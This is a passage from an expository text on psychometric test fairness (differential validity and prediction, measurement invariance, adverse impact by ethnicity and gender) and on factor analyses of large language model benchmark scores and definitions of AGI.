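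Groups can differ in how strongly test scores correlate with ratings (differential validity) without differing in how scores predict ratings (differential prediction). Suppose group A's regression line fits both groups, and ratings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 in A and 8 in B, the correlation is 0.37 in A and 0.30 in B, yet a given score predicts ratings equally well in both.

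### Correlations by ethnic group

The largest comparison of validity is a 2011 meta-analysis by Berry, Clark and McClure, based on American data. The average uncorrected correlation between ability tests and performance was 0.33 for White people (903,779 people), 0.33 for Asian people (80,705), 0.30 for Hispanic people (51,205) and 0.24 for Black people (112,194). The gap between Black and White people varied by setting, as Roth, Le and colleagues, in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, report:

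| Setting | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Education | .34 | .30 |
| Employment | .19 | .16 |
| Military, mostly training grades | .34 | .17 |

Roth and colleagues think range restriction may explain much of this. Applying the same cut-off to everyone lets in only the top end of a lower-scoring group, so that group's scores lose more of their spread. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants, Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average, and a firm sets a single cut-off that admits the top 40% of White applicants. The correlation among those hired would be 0.31 for White employees and 0.23 for Black employees. In simulations, this effect could produce the gaps in education and employment, but not the gap in the military.

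The explanation works only where colleges or employers selected people using the test or something close to it. That is plausible for colleges, but it fits the GATB studies poorly because the employers in those studies had not seen the scores.

Two studies of the SAT corrected for range restriction and for students' choice of courses, with opposite results. In *The Role of Range Restriction and Criterion Contamination in Assessing Differential Validity* (2013), with more than 140,000 students, the corrections widened the gaps in predictive accuracy between groups. In *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* (2019), with 363,004 students, the SAT predicted first-year performance about equally well for Black, Hispanic and White students after correction. A Black–White difference remained for grades over four years, and the SAT was less predictive for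 Asian students than for White students.

### Overprediction and underprediction

For decades most specialists agreed that ability tests either predict equally well for Black, Hispanic and White Americans or slightly overpredict the performance of the two minority groups. Studies of ethnic groups in the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa reached similar conclusions.

In 2010, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce argued in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* that the Cleary test itself could produce this pattern. Their first objection was low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real difference. In one analysis of GATB data, scores correlated with ratings at 0.15 for 17,020 White workers and 0.10 for 1,212 Black workers, and the slopes did not differ significantly. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that the analysis had only a 10% chance of detecting a difference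 of that size.

They also argued that small differences between the lines matter. If an employer used one prediction line for everyone in that sample, it would wrongly reject about 250 of the Black workers. But in a second comparison from the same study, a single line would wrongly accept 1,134 Black workers and wrongly reject 2,451 White ones. So many decisions change because the test predicts performance weakly. If predicted performance rises by only 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of test score, a gap of 0.03 between two lines moves the appropriate cut-off by 0.2 standard deviations of test score, and many people score within that range.

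Their other objection concerns unreliable tests. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.80, and one person from group A and one from group B both score 60. Part of any score is luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies a fifth of the way back towards their group's average. That is 60 for the person from A and

50 + 0.80 × (60 − 50) = 58

for the person from B. Even if ability affects performance identically in both groups, people from B will do slightly worse than people from A with the same score, and the Cleary test will register overprediction. With typical values, Aguinis and colleagues calculate that a study of 1,500 people would find a significant intercept difference 46% of the time when none exists at the level of true ability.

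This is a good reason not to conclude that the tests overstate minority applicants' ability. It matters less to an employer, who sees only the observed score, because people from B with that score still perform slightly worse in the example.

Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, replied with data on more than 475,000 students. Predictions from SAT scores and high-school grades consistently overstated the college grades of Black and Hispanic students. Letting the intercepts differ between groups explained an additional 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points of the variance in grades, and letting the slopes differ added 0.1 to 1.3. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used a method that avoids the disputed intercept test and still found that ability tests typically overpredicted Black workers' job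 performance.

Researchers have continued to argue over the same college data. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, found that a model with a separate intercept and slope for each group fitted best in all 247 Black–White comparisons and all 264 Hispanic–White ones. This is compatible with Mattern and Patterson's result, because the groups' regression lines can differ reliably and still lie close together.

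Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce found in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* that the pattern varied across 176 colleges by more than sample size and range restriction could explain. Tutoring, mentoring and course difficulty could all cause this variation. However, *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021) concluded that the familiar ethnic differences do generalise. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded the 2021 study and the 2019 study of SAT validity, and it employed Mattern and Patterson.

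Studies disagree on whether cognitive ability tests underpredict or overpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. Berry, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants*, found underprediction in most of the conditions they modelled, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021) used 119 studies that measured test scores, performance and validity in the same workers, and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations.

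Whether a test appears to predict equally well for different groups depends heavily on the estimate of its validity. If one group scores 0.76 standard deviations lower on a test, the predicted performance gap is 0.76 times the test's validity. Suppose the real gap is 0.25 standard deviations. With a validity of 0.22, the predicted gap is 0.17, so the test overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance by 0.08. With a validity of 0.51, the predicted gap is 0.39, so the test underpredicts that group's performance by 0.14. Disagreement about the validity of ability tests therefore leads to disagreement about whether they are biased, although correcting for range restriction, which raises the validity estimate, usually widens the performance gap too.

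There is fairly strong evidence that test scores overpredict the performance of Black students and workers on average. For Hispanic workers, the evidence for either overprediction or underprediction is weak. One of the exceptions is in *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures*, which describes 972 garment workers whose employer had objective measures of their output. Ability correlated more strongly with output among Black workers than among White workers, so a common cut-off would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance.

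### Women's university grades

Women get better university grades than men with the same admission scores. In one analysis of almost 500,000 American students, the gap was 0.24 points on the four-point grade scale, according to MinnPost (2016). Mattern and Patterson also found a gap in women's favor.

The pattern also appears in Europe. *Explaining gender gap variation across assessment forms* (2019) reports that Swedish women scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than men in school grades, but about a third of a standard deviation lower on the national university admission test. *Once Upon a Time in the Test* (Schult, 2013) studied three samples of German students. Predictions from tests of mathematical reasoning favoured men most, and those from school grades favoured men least, though school grades still underpredicted women's university grades in two of the three samples.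 Schult's meta-analysis found that using grades and tests together reduced the underprediction without removing it, and that tests for graduate courses did not underpredict women's grades.

As with girls' better GCSE results, women probably earn better college grades than their test scores predict because of something that helps students earn grades but the tests do not measure. Keiser, Sackett and colleagues examined conscientiousness and course choice in *Why Women Perform Better in College Than Admission Scores Would Predict* (2016). If either explains part of the gap, the test may measure ability accurately and still give a biased forecast. Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro note in *Gender-based differential prediction by curriculum samples for college admissions* (2019) that traits like conscientiousness are hard to measure when a university place depends on the answer. They suggest judging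 applicants on a sample of the course work, which draws on the same traits.

### Measurement invariance

The Cleary test compares scores with later performance. Researchers can also examine the test itself for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability can expect the same score whatever their group. They check whether the factors and each subtest's loadings on them are the same across groups, and whether people with equal standing on the factors get equal average scores on each subtest across groups.

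If the loadings differ, a subtest reflects the ability more strongly in one group than in the other. If the averages differ at the same level of ability, something else is raising or lowering one group's scores. For example, a vocabulary question about sailing would be easier for children who live on the coast. Comparing the two groups' average scores would then be misleading, as it was with the apparent fall in French Wechsler scores.

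Researchers can also check individual questions for differences between groups, which is called differential item functioning analysis. PsyPost's *Researchers validate Bildiren non verbal cognitive ability test across diverse demographic groups* describes a 47-question test that passed the overall checks. No question showed a worrying difference between boys and girls, but a few showed moderate to large differences between ethnic groups.

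A test can be invariant and fail the Cleary test, as the example of two people who both score 60 shows. It can also pass the Cleary test without being invariant. If the test in that example unfairly took 2.5 points off everyone in group B, a person from B who scored 60 would have an estimated ability of

50 + 0.80 × (62.5 − 50) = 60

The two groups' lines would then coincide, and the Cleary test would find nothing wrong.

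### Why average scores differ

Equal prediction does not explain why average scores differ between groups. If poor schools lower a group's test scores and also leave its members less prepared for university, the same regression line can predict grades accurately for every group even though the schools caused the gap. Twin studies cannot explain the gap either, because they estimate genetic influence on differences within a population. A difference between two populations could be entirely environmental even if that influence is strong.

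*Factors Related to Mean Score Group Differences on Cognitive Ability Tests* (Cuppello, Zibarras and Corr, 2025) reviewed the proposed explanations for score gaps by gender, ethnicity and social class. Some concern biology or environment, and others concern the test or the conditions in which people take it. Stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group, is an explanation of the second kind. *Stereotype Lift and Stereotype Threat Effects on Subgroup Mean Differences* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that stereotypes account for little of the gaps. People favoured by a stereotype gained only 0.09 of a standard deviation from it.

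### Adverse impact

When groups have different average scores on a test, selecting on that test changes who gets hired, even if it predicts equally well for everyone. A selection method has adverse impact when it accepts one group at a substantially lower rate than another. The US government's 1978 hiring guidelines, discussed in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (Cascio and Aguinis, 2001), included a four-fifths rule of thumb. Under this rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counted as evidence of adverse impact.

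*General mental ability testing and adverse impact in the United Kingdom* (2024) combined more than two million scores from 23 British selection tests. The table gives the average gap between each group and White test-takers, in standard deviations. The last two columns show the share of each group a firm would hire if it set its cut-off to accept 20% or 80% of White applicants, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread.

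| Group | Gap | White rate 20% | White rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.14 | 16% | 76% |
| Asian | 0.33 | 12% | 70% |
| Other | 0.49 | 9% | 64% |
| Black | 0.65 | 7% | 58% |

A selective employer would break the American four-fifths rule for three of the four groups, while the least selective employer would clearly break it only for Black applicants.

Estimates often put the Black–White gap on ability tests in the United States at about one standard deviation. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, by McKay and McDaniel, finds a much smaller gap in work performance, 0.27 standard deviations. Selecting on test scores therefore produces a much larger difference in hiring rates between the groups than selecting on performance would, if employers could observe performance in advance.

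This affects capable applicants in particular. Suppose a test correlates 0.31 with performance and predicts equally well for Black and White applicants, but Black applicants score one standard deviation lower on average. A firm hires everyone who scores above the cut-off that 20% of White applicants reach. Among people who would perform one standard deviation above the White average, it would hire about 29% of the White applicants and 7% of the Black applicants. The Cleary test would find no bias because it compares the performance of people with equal scores, while this example compares the hiring rates of people with equal performance. When average scores differ and prediction is imperfect, a single cut-off generally cannot satisfy both standards of fairness.

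A lower test validity reduces the benefit to the employer but does not change the hiring rates in the table, so the adverse impact stays the same. If the validity is 0.31 instead of 0.51, the gain from hiring the top fifth of applicants falls from 0.71 to 0.43 of a standard deviation.

The lower estimate also weakens the case for adding an ability test to other methods. Suppose a firm uses a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and interview scores correlate 0.30 with test scores. Adding a test with a validity of 0.51 would raise the combined validity to 0.58, but a test with a validity of 0.31 would raise it only to 0.46. If the older figure is right, an employer loses a lot of accuracy by dropping the test or giving it less weight. If the newer figure is right, the loss is small enough that many employers might accept it to hire a more diverse group.

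## General factors in the test scores of AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have applied factor analysis to AI systems. Most of these studies concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write code. Developers measure them with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks. By treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test, researchers can compute a table of correlations like Spearman's.

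### Three factors or one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated 0.56 on average. The researchers extracted three factors, which they called comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (31%) and language modelling, or predicting the next word (17%). They concluded that the models' performance does not reflect a single ability. The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few language models.

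These results are compatible with a general factor, because the three factors correlated with one another. Comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and those two correlated 0.22. The formula that gives a squared loading from three correlations puts comprehension at

0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22 = 1.00

so a broader factor behind the three would be practically the same thing as comprehension. That is weak evidence for such a factor, since one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, and with 29 models the 0.22 could really be zero.

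Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies of one another, so they kept only 591. They grouped 12 tests under four broad abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

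All 66 correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73. A model with a general factor above the four broad abilities produced negative variances, which are impossible. A bifactor model with only one group factor, shared by knowledge and reading, fitted acceptably. In that model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people, and omega hierarchical was 0.94.

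Some of that extra strength comes from more reliable tests. Models do not get tired, and a benchmark can have thousands of questions. The benchmarks' median reliability was 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put a Wechsler subtest's reliability at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting a typical human correlation of 0.47 for two reliabilities of 0.78 gives 0.60, which closes about half the gap to the 0.73 for AI models.

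The battery was also narrow. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. The three tests of subject knowledge correlated 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were in effect one test counted three times. Among people, the Cattell Culture Fair Test showed that a battery of similar tests can produce a strong factor that is not very general.

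Reliabilities of this kind measure only how consistent results are across the questions within a benchmark, not errors that affect the whole benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and found substantial measurement noise in the overall scores on a popular leaderboard.

### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" because they had no spatial tests and were not sure that the models' scores reflect intelligence at all.

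They doubt that the test questions are new to the AI systems. An intelligence test should require people to solve unfamiliar problems, but a language model may have learned from the questions themselves or from very similar text. Its scores might then reflect achievement, as school exam scores do. In 2011 an IBM program called Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the psychologist Douglas Detterman replied that IBM had built it for that quiz. He proposed giving the program a new set of IQ tests that its makers had not prepared it for.

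Ilić and Gignac left the question open. Later writers have not always made this clear. For example, a 2026 paper by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute calls the factor "artificial general achievement".

### Later studies

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But language models still struggle with some tasks that people find trivial, and the researchers argue that standard benchmarks do not test the basic abilities these tasks require.

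They therefore adapted Raven's matrices, a search task for spatial working memory, and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The best models matched or beat people when the material was text, but models found all three tests harder with images. On the memory task, one of GPT-5's scores rose from 0.63 with images alone to 0.99 when a text description was added. On the matrices, people did better with figures, scoring 0.81 compared with about 0.44 with text symbols, though only nine people took the text version. Scores on the new tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but the new tests also measured something the benchmarks did not. A general factor from text benchmarks therefore gives little information about how well a model handles images.

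*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the table is empty, because developers rarely report old benchmarks for new models. All 28 correlations among a set of eight benchmarks were positive. The paper at one point gives the number of benchmarks in this set as six, but six benchmarks have only 15 pairs. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

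The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, so a benchmark's subject makes surprisingly little difference to how it ranks models. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after the main dimension and calls it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

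| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | .56 | 33%, with others at 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | .73 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | – | 90% (first component) |

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He split the models into four periods and calculated the first component for each from four benchmarks: MMLU, two in mathematics and one in programming. The last column of the table gives roughly what the first component would average if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

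| Released | Models | First component | By chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 72% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 46% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 48% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 60% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is the paper's most striking result but also its weakest, because the last group has only four models. With so few models, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small for a statistical test.

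The fall from 92% to 80% has better support, since both figures are far above chance. Krakauer attributes it to developers trying different approaches after a period in which they all built larger versions of much the same design. Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks had become too easy, so scores bunched near the top, as very able people's do on easy tests, and the correlations fell. With seven or eight models in a group, one unusual model could also change the figure considerably.

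Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in the residuals, the parts of the scores left after removing the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of their ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. When five tests have equal weights in that component, each model's five residuals must add up to zero, so they correlate −1/4 on average whatever the models are like. The pattern of the correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53), which suggests two group factors.

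### Why these figures do not mean what human ones do

Psychologists try to sample people who represent a population and who are about the same age, or they adjust for age. The models in these studies are whichever ones developers released and somebody tested, and they come from different years. Later models are better at almost everything, so pooling several years produces positive correlations even between unrelated skills. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores. If those two skills had nothing else in common, they would still correlate

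√(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58

Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks that cover long periods.

Krakauer removed the trend over time by comparing each model's score with the one expected for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. The general factor is therefore weaker, but still present, after accounting for release date.

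Many models on Hugging Face are also modified versions of a few originals, so 591 models give less information than 591 unrelated people would. However, Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with looser selection rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. Training data overlap too. A model trained on more of the web is trained on more history, medicine and mathematics at once, which could produce positive correlations without any general ability, much as Thomson's overlapping elements do. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on the main benchmarks, often on several at once.

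### Model size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models generally score higher. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size correlated 0.54 with the general factor, with the biggest gains below about 10 billion parameters. In the smaller sample of Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of size correlated 0.70 with comprehension and about 0.5 with the other two factors.

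Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models' scores on that factor. Kearns then built size into the analysis and put the puzzle scores on a scale that allows for guessing and for gains that level off. This gave three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

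Most of that result, however, came from the new scale. When Kearns changed the scale without adjusting for size, he got almost the same three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Size also left much unexplained in his other results. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between puzzles only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the human level.

Kearns also left out each set of puzzles in turn and predicted its scores for the models that did best on it. Predictions from model size alone had an average error of 3.56. Using dimensions extracted from the other puzzles reduced the error to 1.47, and his own method reduced it to 1.16, though the difference between those two was not statistically significant. If the dominant factor were only size, the other puzzles should not have predicted the scores so much better than size did.

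A link with size would not make the factor an illusion either. A model's size affects many of its abilities, as a common cause would. Size accounts for 29% of the differences in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and 47% in Kearns's, whereas the best-known physical candidates in people, such as brain volume, explain very little. This does not strengthen the evidence for a common cause in people, because developers choose a model's size and train larger models on more text, and nothing comparable happens with people.

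### Two meanings of "general"

In discussions of AI, "general" usually means that one system can do many different things. This neither implies nor follows from a general factor in the psychological sense, which describes correlated differences across a population.

Suppose ten models score between 1% and 5% on every test and rank in the same order on each. The rank correlations between tests are perfect and one factor explains them all, yet none of the models can do much. Now suppose ten models score between 95% and 99% on every test, and their order changes at random from one test to the next. There is no general factor, but every model is broadly competent. As with the town where everyone is equally good at every test, we can't tell what the members can do from the absence of a general factor.

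A first component of 90% therefore does not show that any model is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), nor would a fall to 64% show that models are moving away from it. Krakauer treats the claim that a model is approaching AGI as a claim about the correlations between benchmarks, but most people who make it mean something else. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists and the public generally use AGI to mean a human level of ability, whereas general intelligence in people exists at every level. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier proposed that AGI should refer to the positive correlations between benchmarks instead, but few have adopted the idea.

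Breadth and level of ability are also separate. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is better than any person at one narrow task, while the first large language models were poor at many tasks. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its Astra model, some researchers, who count breadth alone, replied that AGI had arrived years earlier. Others said it had not arrived, because the models need far more text than a person does to learn.

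### Definitions of AGI that use the CHC model

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made the most direct use of intelligence research in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". To measure this, they took broad abilities from the CHC model, adapted the kinds of test psychologists give to people, and combined the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains to CHC abilities, pairing reasoning with fluid ability and knowledge with crystallized ability.

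This definition uses "general" to mean broad. It treats the middle level of the CHC model as a list of abilities a system should have, and it does not use g. An AI system could be scored this way even if no other system existed, whereas a general factor can only be estimated from the scores of a population.

Researchers identified the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model from how test scores correlate across people, so that evidence does not show that the same list is right for AI systems. In language models, Ilić and Gignac could not recover the four abilities they expected. A domain can still be worth testing because people need it, but that is a judgement about what matters and has to be justified separately.

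The total also depends on how the domains are combined. If one model scores 50 in two domains and another scores 90 and 10, both average 50, but their geometric means (the square root of the product of the two scores) are 50 and 30. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ways of averaging and favours balance, arguing that the CHC model treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain. The CHC model doesn't require this. An IQ is a total, so a strong vocabulary can make up for weak spatial reasoning.

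*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares this definition with others and rates it highly for naming a clear comparison group. The systems of 2024 and 2025 did not meet the definition, with strong knowledge but weak long-term memory. The definition does not specify whether a model has to act on its own or only answer when asked, which makes a large difference to what it could do in a job.

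### The case for dropping "intelligence"

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want AI researchers to measure generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions behind intelligence benchmarks: that a system should do well on many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that causes good performance. They keep only the first, and define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, with no claim about what causes that performance.

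Their reasons are partly practical. Models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often described as an intelligence test, do not reliably do better in LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, or on tasks such as extracting names from documents. They also argue that psychologists have never agreed on what intelligence is, so AI researchers who use the word take on the same disagreement.

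The proposal doesn't require settling whether g is a cause, just as a price index needs no theory of inflation. But someone must still choose which tasks to include and how much each one counts. The model that ranks as most general may change if coding makes up half of the tasks instead of a tenth. An average can also hide where a model fails. Dhar and colleagues give the example of two systems with the same average, one of which fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They would therefore also measure how success falls as tasks get harder.

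Benchmarks from different categories correlate at 0.68, so two reasonable selections of tasks will usually rank models in a similar order, at least when the models differ widely in age. These correlations justify using an average, whatever causes them.

### Whether the factor predicts real work

The case for using ability tests on people rests on validity coefficients, the correlations between test scores and outcomes such as grades or job performance. None of these factor analyses includes one for AI systems. Kearns came closest, but he predicted scores on one set of puzzles from scores on others, which is like predicting a person's score on one Wechsler subtest from their scores on the rest.

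Some researchers have begun to test individual benchmarks against work tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study that used GDPval, a benchmark made from the tasks of professionals in many occupations. The researchers wrote new benchmarks for particular occupations and found that, in most comparisons, these predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. The study included only ten models, and with ten cases an observed correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.95. *One Capability or Many?* also reports that checking economic benchmarks by their correlations with other benchmarks gives results that conflict with checking them by what they predict.

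GDPval resembles the work-sample tests that employers give to applicants. It measures how well a model does a defined task, but not whether a firm that uses the model for a year gets more or better work done. Ability tests predicted people's scores on work samples better than they predicted supervisors' ratings or production records, so a benchmark's correlation with GDPval scores could overstate how well the benchmark predicts performance in ordinary use.

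Release dates would also distort such a study. Later models do better on both benchmarks and work tasks, so almost any benchmark would seem to have high validity if the models were released over several years. A firm choosing a model usually compares a few released within months of one another, and range restriction would make the correlation among those much lower.
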